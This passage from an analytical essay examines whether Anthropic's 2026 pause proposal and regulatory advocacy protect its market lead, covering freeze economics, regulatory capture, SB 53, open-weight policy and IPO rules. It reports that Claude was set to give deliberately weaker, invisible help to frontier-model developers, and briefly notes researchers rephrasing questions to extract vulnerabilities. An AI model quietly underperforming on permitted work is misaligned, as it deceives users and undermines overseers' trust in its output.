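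The same freeze costs the leader $15 billion if the leader instead improves by 30 points a year, perhaps because its models are helping to build their successors, while the follower still improves by 20. Without a freeze, the lead grows from 10 points to 20 in the first year and to 30 in the second, and the leader earns $15 billion and then $25 billion from it. With a freeze, those earnings are $10 billion and then $15 billion.

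| Leader's improvement per year (follower's is 20) | Two-year value of the lead, no freeze | Two-year value, one-year freeze | Effect on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points: the follower catches up | $5 billion | $15 billion | Gains $10 billion |
| 20 points: the gap stays the same | $20 billion | $20 billion | None |
| 30 points: the leader pulls away | $40 billion | $25 billion | Loses $15 billion |

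In each row, the freeze gives the leader one more year at today's gap and takes away the last year of the period. A leader should therefore want a freeze if it expects the gap to be smaller in that last year than it is now, and oppose one if it expects the gap to grow.

The example favors the accusation by assuming that the follower stops too. If the rule instead only forbade training anything better than the leader's current model, the follower in the first case could continue from 90 points to 100 and erase the lead in six months. The leader would then earn $2.5 billion over the two years, half of what it would have earned with no freeze.

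Anthropic's essay doesn't clearly specify the kind of pause. Favaro and Clark ask developers "at or near the frontier" to participate, so companies further back might be free to keep training and narrow the gap, the outcome the essay warned about.

### Was the lead growing or shrinking?

The accusation is strongest if the essay is wrong that progress is accelerating. If progress is levelling off, competitors will soon catch up, and a pause would preserve a lead that would otherwise disappear. But if each model speeds up the development of the next, as Anthropic argued, the company with the best model has a good chance of pulling away, and a pause would deprive it of the most valuable part of the race.

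For this reason, some critics are better placed to make the charge than others. Gary Marcus, whom Futurism quoted, wrote that Anthropic had really shown only "just faster coding". Someone who takes that view can consistently suspect the company of wanting a pause to protect its lead. Mueller can too, because he regards self-improving AI as only theoretical and thinks a shortage of training capacity will hold it back. But a critic who believes Claude is about to speed up its own development has to explain why Anthropic would want to interrupt it.

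The essay's public evidence for acceleration is the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete by themselves, measured by how long the tasks take people. Anthropic reported that this length used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. The three models it gave as examples do not show that speed-up. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. An eightfold increase in a year is still very fast, and three models from one company are too few to establish the trend for the whole field.

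Even if AI does speed up AI research, the leader would not necessarily pull away. OpenAI's models help OpenAI's researchers too, and if everyone speeds up by the same proportion, the follower may stay about as many months behind. In the essay's most extreme scenario, where AI systems build their own successors, progress is only as fast as the available compute allows. If Domingos was right, Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI. Someone who fully accepts the warning about recursive self-improvement could therefore still suspect Anthropic of wanting to stop the race before compute decided the winner.

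By November, Anthropic's lead looked small. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) judged from the current situation that Anthropic would end up less than a month ahead. Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

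Neither estimate is a measurement, and Amodei had a reason to stress how close the race was, since he was explaining the downside of a delay. Still, compared with the impression Fable made in June, the estimates suggest that the gap was closing. A freeze helps a leader in that situation. But a closing gap also means that Anthropic had less of a lead to protect, and that much of the benefit would have come from not being overtaken.

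### What the terms of the proposal rule out

Even a pause that applied equally to every AI developer would suit whichever one was ahead. Pointing out that the proposal would bind Anthropic too is therefore a weak defense by itself.

Verification addresses the narrower suspicion that Anthropic would persuade others to stop and then carry on itself. Competitors could check whether Anthropic had stopped, but this would not remove the lead it had when the pause began.

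A much better reply is that a pause would need competitors' consent. A company that expects to overtake Anthropic within a year has good reason to refuse a year-long freeze, and if it refuses, Anthropic has said only that it expects to pause when others do. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the arrangement would remain viable only if both the United States and China took part. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) went further, repeating an earlier argument that an effective moratorium needs every government and every firm in the computer industry to take part, and that "not all businesses or governments really want to pause".

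If these analysts are right, the proposal is a poor way to protect a lead, because the pause will not happen. The lack of an end date makes agreement even less likely. Hahn objected that Anthropic had described the pause button without saying what alignment research would have to achieve before work could resume. A competitor that is behind might accept a six-month pause, but would hardly accept one with no defined end.

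Competitors might agree anyway if a slowdown suited all the leading labs. The Chinese business commentary account 锦缎 (2026) made this case in September in *阿莫迪的响指* ("Amodei's snap of the fingers"), after Amodei published a longer essay urging the industry to slow down. It argued that when competitors all call for a speed limit, either there is a cliff ahead or the front-runner wants to make its lead permanent, and that the cruellest guess is that both are true.

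锦缎 argued that a slowdown would give every lab a respectable reason to spend less on an arms race costing trillions of dollars. It would also reassure companies that build software on AI models that the next generation won't soon make their work obsolete, so they would invest more in the current models and pay to use them more. 锦缎 believed that Anthropic had already passed OpenAI in selling to these companies and could meet its revenue targets from those sales without a new model.

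This is a more convincing account of a moat than the idea that a pause would simply freeze the race. Customers who have built products around Claude may stay for years, well beyond the few months that a lead in model quality may last. Rolfes similarly told DW that the real contest is over "which AI engine gets embedded inside the world's largest companies". But if this account is right, Anthropic's competitors also have a reason to reject a pause, since slower progress would leave them less opportunity to win those customers with something better.

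One part of the September plan supports the accusation. According to 锦缎's summary, the plan made a continued American lead over China a precondition, to be kept by blocking chip exports and cracking down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Favaro and Clark had asked for neither in their June essay. Both measures would hold Chinese developers back whether or not anyone paused.

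### Elon Musk and the 2023 letter

An earlier call for an AI pause met the same suspicion. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt. Elon Musk signed it, as Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* noted. That July he launched xAI, which develops the Grok models and competes with OpenAI and Anthropic.

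Musk had no lead to protect in 2023, so people suspected he wanted time to catch up. The letter's terms would have allowed this, because they covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and a newcomer could have trained for months without reaching that level. In the invented example, a pause of this design eliminated the leader's advantage.

Mueller asked whether Anthropic wanted to catch up or stay ahead. The weakness of this question is that it would make any company proposing a pause look self-interested, since a leader would be protecting its position and a follower would be buying time. What Musk and Anthropic did after their proposals is a better guide to their motives. Musk asked for an immediate halt and then entered the race, which is hard to reconcile with the letter, although he could reply that nobody had stopped by then. Anthropic also kept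 building after June, but it had asked for an option to pause that did not yet exist.

Amodei's own change of mind can be read both ways. In September he said that the 2023 proposal had made no sense because the models of that time could barely act as agents, and studying alignment on them was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models, he argued, are an almost inexhaustible source of insight. That difference is real, but a sceptic will add that the lead also passed from OpenAI to Anthropic between 2023 and 2026.

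When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly agreed, according to CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). 锦缎 noted that Musk's agreement was sudden. A few days earlier he had dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction as a "psy op" (psychological warfare).

The two men run companies that a pause would supposedly keep behind Anthropic, so their agreement is evidence against the accusation. It is weak evidence, because agreeing in public commits them to little while no mechanism for a pause exists, and because Musk was also a supplier to Anthropic, which had recently begun renting capacity in his Colossus data centre.

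### Limits on competitors and a delay at home

The best evidence for the charge is a limit Anthropic placed on Claude without waiting for anyone's consent. In the system card for Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that Claude would deliberately give weaker help to people developing frontier language models. The limit, described in a passage Stratechery quoted, covered work such as designing specialised chips and building systems for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Users would not be able to see when the limit was active. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

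Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers whose systems might pose similar risks without similar safeguards, a reason close to the one in the June essay. It also pointed out that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. After objections, the company kept the restriction but made it visible and had Fable pass such requests to the older Opus 4.8.

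Outside developers lost help that, according to the essay, Anthropic's own staff were using every day to build the next Claude. Stratechery concluded that Anthropic doesn't think anyone else should be making frontier models, but it also argued that the company sincerely believes in its safety reasons and that they keep turning out to be "great for business". On that view, whether Anthropic has a hidden motive is irrelevant, because a company that believes in its reasons may hold its competitors back more confidently than a cynical one would.

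The complaint persisted late into the year. On 30 November, Wright (2026) reported in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* that developers were accusing Anthropic of interfering with competing AI projects, and that critics questioned whether its safeguards also protected its competitive interests.

The best evidence against the charge was reported the same day. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. He added that no incident had forced the decision and that it did not depend on a competitor stopping first.

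The delay was to last at least six weeks, which is longer than Anthropic's whole lead if CA23's estimate of less than a month is right. It is uncertain how much the delay set Anthropic back, because a late start to pretraining may not delay the finished model by as much, and Anthropic kept selling Claude in the meantime. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety. A company mainly concerned with staying ahead would have little reason to delay pretraining or reassign those researchers.

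CA23 offers an explanation that fits both the restrictions and the delay. In this account, Anthropic's strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then "burn its lead" on alignment research before going further. Anthropic would want competitors held back so that it had time for that research. CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic may have very little lead left by then.

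## The charge that Anthropic wants rules that shut out rivals

Some critics think Anthropic's real aim is regulation that is expensive to comply with, because a law can protect a company for years, whereas a lead of a few weeks or months gives it little protection. Unlike a freeze, which would hold every company where it stood, expensive rules would let Anthropic keep building and selling new models while smaller companies struggled to pay for the tests, reports and lawyers they needed to compete.

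If a testing law cost every developer $20 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, a developer with $100 million in annual sales would spend 20% of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.04%, based on its annualized revenue of about $47 billion in May 2026.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit, which people now call regulatory capture. One benefit he listed was control over the entry of new competitors. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start up since the board's creation in 1938.

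Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit when its competitors' costs rise, even if its own costs rise too. It doesn't need to drive them out of business or sell at a loss, as it would in a price war.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how rules that shut out rivals win support. Baptists backed laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers backed the same laws because they could then sell without legal competition.

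In Yandle's example, the Baptists who support a rule on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profit from it are different people. Anthropic could be both, though its critics see it as a bootlegger and its defenders see it as a Baptist. Since a sincere company can still profit from a rule, the best test of the charge is who would have to comply with the rules Anthropic supported, and how much that would cost them.

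### Sacks, Clark and Amodei

The best-known version of the charge began with "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay Jack Clark published in October 2025. Clark later co-wrote the June 2026 essay. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reported that he described himself in the 2025 essay as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quoted his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

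David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

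The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, partly because it exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption, and that harming startups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers.

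The point about customers answers only part of the charge. Anthropic could want many startups to build apps on Claude but few to train their own models, because those that do may become competitors.

When the June essay appeared, SiliconANGLE recalled Sacks's accusation and said it included a fear that regulation would effectively ban cheaper open-source models. Sacks revived the charge himself on 11 June, writing that it had been controversial eight months earlier and "now look how many people are saying it", though the spread of the charge does not show that it was right.

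Newcomer and Dotan (2026), in *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*, reproduced Sacks' post and disagreed with it. They accepted that regulation often helps established companies, and recalled that Facebook's past request for regulation had felt calculated. But they thought Anthropic's long record of worrying about safety showed that it was sincere. They also argued that supporting regulation helped the company recruit and keep the best AI researchers. If so, Anthropic could profit from its position even if no law kept competitors out.

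The argument resumed in August, after the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei say that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", Kahn reported. Baker later thanked Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, for "setting the record straight", but said people had believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

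In his reply to Baker on 15 August, Amodei rejected the idea that AI must either be concentrated in a few hands through regulation or be distributed widely. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He thought AI would tend to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much compute.

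If he is right about compute, compliance costs may have little effect on who can enter the market, because a company that can raise billions of dollars for chips can probably pay for safety tests. But that argument doesn't apply to a developer who has found a much cheaper way to build a good model, and established companies have the most reason to fear that kind of competitor.

Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. He wrote that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such constraint. He said Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it too powerful to centralise.

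Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety and labour rules, although large chains probably find compliance easier. He also noted that China already has some AI laws stricter than American ones, such as rules on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about how many AI developers would survive, because a frontier lab costs far more to open than a restaurant.

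### The power to block a model

On 10 June, six days after the June essay, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for much stronger regulation than Anthropic had previously supported. He argued that requiring companies to disclose their safety practices was no longer enough, and that governments should treat frontier models more like cars, airplanes or drugs. Outside evaluators would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter" its deployment.

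Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) reported that Amodei also told Axios that governments should be able to stop companies from building systems they considered too dangerous. His essay refers instead to deployment. A deployment ban would stop a company from releasing a finished model, while a ban on building could stop it from training the model at all.

This proposal fits the capture charge much better than the pause option does. A pause would stop Anthropic's own development and require the consent of its main competitors, including some abroad, whereas a licensing law needs only one government. The law could last indefinitely, and Anthropic could keep releasing models as long as they passed. Newcomers covered by the law would also have to pass, possibly before earning anything from their models. Favaro and Clark did not ask for governments to have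 this power in their June essay, so critics who mention capture are objecting to the policy Amodei published the following week.

Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft as safe. Stigler's example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, also regulated aviation, but it controlled which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. A safety agency has less direct control over competition, but it can still keep companies out if its tests are slow or expensive, which was what Sacks feared.

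Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) lists several options for limiting the agency's power. The agency might have to ask a court to impose a penalty, and it might be allowed to act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Developers could also challenge its decisions in an expedited court review. These limits would make it harder for officials to favour Anthropic, but they would not reduce the cost of the tests.

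The federal government had already moved in this direction. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary programme that let officials examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners. The group worried mainly that national security agencies would gain control over AI, and thought Anthropic's warnings encouraged those agencies to see AI as a weapon. Amodei welcomed the order but wanted more, including mandatory tests.

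In September, Sacks, by then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

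The cartel objection applies to a pause, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law even if they do it for safety. The liability objection doesn't match Anthropic's June framework, in which Anthropic proposed that complying with federal rules should not give a developer immunity from state liability law or a presumption in its favour.

### Who would have to comply

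Amodei's claim to favour smaller competitors is easiest to check against SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The law regulates developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

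Amodei wrote in August that SB 53 and an earlier California bill "completely exempt" companies below a certain revenue or training cost. SB 53 does exempt companies below its computing threshold, but a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a short report with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's whistleblower protections also apply to it.

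Anthropic's June framework would exempt more of the smaller companies. Its computing threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ operations, but it applies only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Developer | Duties under SB 53 | Duties under Anthropic's June framework |
|---|---|---|
| Trains only models below 10²⁵ operations | None | None |
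| Trains a model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, with AI revenue above $500 million | None | Full |
| Trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue below $500 million and AI research spending below $1 billion | Short report, incident reports, whistleblower protections | None |
| Trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue below $500 million but AI research spending above $1 billion | Short report, incident reports, whistleblower protections | Full |
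| Trains a model above 10²⁶ operations, with AI revenue above $500 million | Full | Full |

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, argued that Anthropic could afford to comply with complex rules while a ten-person startup could not. But Anthropic's framework would impose no obligations on that startup unless it earned or spent very large sums. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* observed that the thresholds would cover only a small number of companies. Anthropic and OpenAI would be among them.

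SB 53 is also a poor example of a plot against startups, because lawmakers weakened it in response to opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the weakened bill. Two business groups still opposed it, and three others wanted further changes.

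Sacks exaggerated, at least about SB 53, when he held Anthropic mainly responsible for state regulation. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which followed the recommendations of a panel that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, and the state Senate voted for it 37 to 0. Anthropic was still an influential supporter. Amodei wrote that the company had helped pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

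SB 53 probably cost Anthropic little. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. A law that requires what one company already does is a cheap way for it to raise its competitors' costs, but those costs would not rise much for its largest competitors if they were already following similar practices.

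Anthropic also argued that, without the law, competition might tempt labs to cut back their safety work. It openly wanted to stop competitors from gaining an advantage this way. It had in mind other labs with powerful models, so this is a plausible commercial reason for supporting the law that doesn't depend on driving out startups.

Smaller companies would face some of the costs only as they grew. *More on SB 53*, from the newsletter Out of Control, opposed the bill but granted that its exemption for companies below a revenue threshold arguably kept it from becoming a moat for established companies. It warned, however, that such a threshold can discourage growth and reduce the number of challengers. In its hypothetical example, a company exempt at $499 million in sales would owe $20 million a year, about 4% of its revenue, once sales reached $501 million.

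The threshold in SB 53 also counts revenue from any business, so a bank or retailer that trained a frontier model would face the full duties. Out of Control said this might push such companies to license models instead, which would benefit sellers like Anthropic, but predicted that nearly all of them would do so anyway because training is so expensive. Anthropic's June framework avoids this problem by counting only AI revenue. But its alternative test, based on research spending, could impose the full duties on a well-funded newcomer before it had sold anything.

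The newsletter described compliance programmes as expensive but gave no figure. For a small frontier developer under SB 53, the regular paperwork looks light, and a typical product page would already include much of it. Anthropic's framework would cost covered companies much more, since it requires outside evaluations, regular risk reports and strong security, but nearly all of those companies could afford it. The main danger to small developers is that lawmakers might later lower the thresholds. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might eventually need regulation too.

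### Open-weight models

Anthropic's position on open-weight models is harder to defend as neutral. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

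Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies selling access to closed models would benefit from restrictions on free alternatives. Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He also argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not stop criminals or hostile governments from using them.

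He instead wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and crack down on large-scale distillation. He agreed with much of the companies' letter, but not with its claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he said a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defence could take years.

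Under Anthropic's June framework, a closed model might pass an evaluation that an equally capable open model would fail, because the evaluator would judge whether each model posed a significant catastrophic risk with its safeguards active. A closed developer can monitor users, update its safeguards or cut off access. As Amodei pointed out, a developer that has released a model's weights can't withdraw them, and it is very difficult to keep safeguards in place.

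That result could be justified if the open model were more dangerous. It would also remove a cheap competitor, so the safety argument and the capture charge could both be right. Amodei wanted tests to settle how dangerous open models are, and he pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make them safer.

SB 53 posed a smaller problem for open-weight developers. *Out of Control* warned that the bill might hold developers responsible for updating their reports after strangers modified their models, even if the developers didn't know about the changes. It said one added sentence could solve this. *SB 53 FAQs*, which described an earlier draft, argued that the rules on safety incidents were flexible enough for open-source developers to meet, and that small developers would not be covered at all.

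The revenue exemption would offer small companies less protection if lawmakers adopted the July proposal on its own. Anthropic's June framework exempts small companies, but in July Amodei asked for tests of every sufficiently capable model. He described proposals that would leave out less capable models, "such as those from startups and academia". A startup that caught up with the frontier might then need government approval for its model just as it became a serious competitor.

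### When the government acted against Anthropic

In 2026, the government used its power over AI companies against Anthropic more than once. In March, after the dispute over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wrote that it had kicked Anthropic out of the building "forever".

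On 12 June, two days after Amodei argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models, Anthropic announced it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. According to Roytburg, the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. The restriction was temporary, but it showed investors that the government could shut down the company's main product overnight.

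Officials reportedly acted after researchers at Amazon found they could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the problem minor and said competing models could do the same. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government was deciding.

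The administration restricted OpenAI as well as Anthropic, asking it to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* described the two actions together as a de facto licensing scheme. The first American effort to block frontier models therefore affected the two leading labs rather than small developers.

These events are good evidence that Anthropic had not captured the federal government, because a company that controlled its regulators would not have had its best models switched off in the week it released one of them. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic's intentions, since an attempt at capture can fail. Sacks had accused the company of having a strategy for capture, and had complained mainly about state laws, which these federal actions did not affect.

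Amazon's part in the episode shows how a competitor could exploit a blocking power. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, but it also sells competing models. Roytburg reported that Amazon may simply have been alarmed by what its researchers found, though some analysts suspected a commercial motive. If the analysts were right, Amazon was raising the costs of a rival, Anthropic.

Anthropic kept asking for mandatory testing in July and August, after it had learned how much officials' power to restrict models could harm it. This makes it less likely that the company supported regulation only because it expected the burden to fall on competitors. But the experience also gave it a selfish reason to want a formal law, because officials had been able to restrict its models without published standards, while its own framework offered equal treatment and a quick appeal to a court. Anthropic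 could benefit from those protections even if the law kept no competitors out of the market.

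## The timing of the call just before the stock market listing

New laws would take years to benefit Anthropic, but its stock market listing was much closer. On 1 June 2026, three days before the essay, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted draft IPO papers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Journalists soon connected the filing to the essay.

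Bloomberg called the essay "another bombshell" from a company that had filed to go public days earlier, and noted that Anthropic was suggesting slowing technologies "that have been minting cash" for it. Nolan wrote in Fortune that the timing was "raising some eyebrows" and that some unnamed observers wondered whether the call was also a way to stir up hype. The word "also" leaves open the possibility that the warning was sincere as well as useful to the company. Nolan added that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to list first in the hope of gaining an advantage with investors.

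The trade publication InvestmentNews gave a different reason the timing looked strange. Its article *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* (2026) said "it might seem odd" for a company expecting a valuation of nearly $1 trillion to consider stopping work in its own industry.

Gizmodo argued that Anthropic would soon have a legal duty, "like all publicly traded companies", to do what is best for its shareholders, and that few people see slowing down as a winning financial strategy. It suspected that this was why Anthropic had hedged its wording and given "what feels like a halfhearted commitment" to pause if others did.

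### Hype and hedging

The hype theory and Gizmodo's theory make opposite assumptions about investors. In the hype theory, Anthropic was trying to raise its share price, which would work only if investors like hearing that AI may soon build itself. Gizmodo's theory that Anthropic was hedging so as not to upset investors assumes they dislike hearing that the company might stop.

Both could still be right, because they concern different parts of the essay. A company writing for investors would boast about Claude and be vague about pausing. Favaro and Clark did put an inflated productivity figure near the top of the essay, and they attached heavy conditions to the pause at the essay's end.

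However, the call's conditions and its date both have other explanations. The conditions follow from Anthropic's view, which it held before it filed, that a lab stopping alone would only change who is in front. Nolan recalled that in February Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors pressed ahead. Several of the essay's measurements run up to May 2026, so early June was a natural time to publish them.

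The closeness of the two dates is weak evidence, because Anthropic was raising money for much of the year. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety policies, the company raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion. A larger round followed in May. An essay published at almost any time in the first half of 2026 would have come shortly before or after some appeal to investors. The shares did not start trading until 19 November, 24 weeks after the essay, so any excitement it caused had a long time to fade.

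### What a company may say before its IPO

American "quiet period" rules, which come mainly from the Securities Act of 1933, limit how much a company may stir up interest in its shares when it goes public. Until the company publicly files its registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus, it may not offer shares to the general public in writing or in conversation. After filing, it may pitch them at a road show, a series of presentations to investors, but written offers must generally take the form of a prospectus. It can complete sales only once the SEC declares the registration statement effective.

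A confidential draft does not count as a public filing, so the first and strictest stage lasted until Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October, and it covered the June essay.

Publicity can legally count as an offer if it stirs up interest in a company's shares, even if it never mentions them. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before Google's IPO. Google then put the whole article in its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy shares back from investors if a court found a violation.

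Companies don't have to fall silent, though, because the SEC allows several exceptions:

- Rule 135 permits a bare notice that an offering is planned. Anthropic cited this rule on 1 June, when it said that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares and that the notice was "not an offer to sell securities".
- Rule 163B lets a company sound out large institutional investors.
- Rule 169 lets an unlisted company go on publishing the factual information it regularly gives its customers, but not forecasts.
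- Rule 163A protects statements made more than 30 days before the public filing if they do not mention the offering. The company must also take reasonable steps to stop them from spreading during those last 30 days.

The June essay appeared 144 days before the public filing, so Rule 163A looks like the most relevant exception. Rule 169 fits less well because much of the essay is about the future. Neither Gizmodo nor Nolan suggested that Anthropic had broken any of these rules.

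A gloomy tone would not have protected the company, because the passages most likely to attract buyers are the ones about how much Claude can do, whatever warning follows them. A deliberate campaign to talk up the shares would have risked a delay to the IPO and claims for refunds, which makes such a campaign somewhat less likely. But the rules cannot stop investors from reading what a company normally publishes. Anthropic had been writing about the dangers of AI for years, so it could reach investors by continuing to do so.

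### Did future shareholders tie Anthropic's hands?

Gizmodo was wrong about when a duty to shareholders begins. The duty comes from the law under which a company incorporates, and a private company with outside investors, as Anthropic was in June, already has it. Listing adds regular financial reports, a daily share price and many more shareholders who can sue.

The duty is also looser than Gizmodo implied. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), where courts rarely overrule directors who make an informed business decision in good faith. Even an ordinary company's board could delay a product it thought unsafe.

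The duty is much stricter when someone offers to buy the company. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argued that Twitter's directors could not have rejected Musk's offer merely because they did not trust him to police public debate, since he was offering far more than their advisers thought the company was worth.

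Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form meant to avoid that situation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit stated in its charter. That benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. The directors could therefore defend a costly pause as part of their duty.

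The directors could also defend the decision not to pause. The law requires them to weigh the public benefit but doesn't specify how much weight to give it. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how directors strike that balance. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic added a second protection, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees hold a single special share that gives them votes but no financial stake. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of those shareholders' votes. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

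The trust can choose a majority of the board, but it has less power than that suggests. Gadinis noted that it cannot make everyday decisions and "may not be able to remove a majority" of the directors if it disagrees with them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

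Outside shareholders have even less power. Sharma (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that they can enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of a certain class of votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. Few investors could afford such a stake at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

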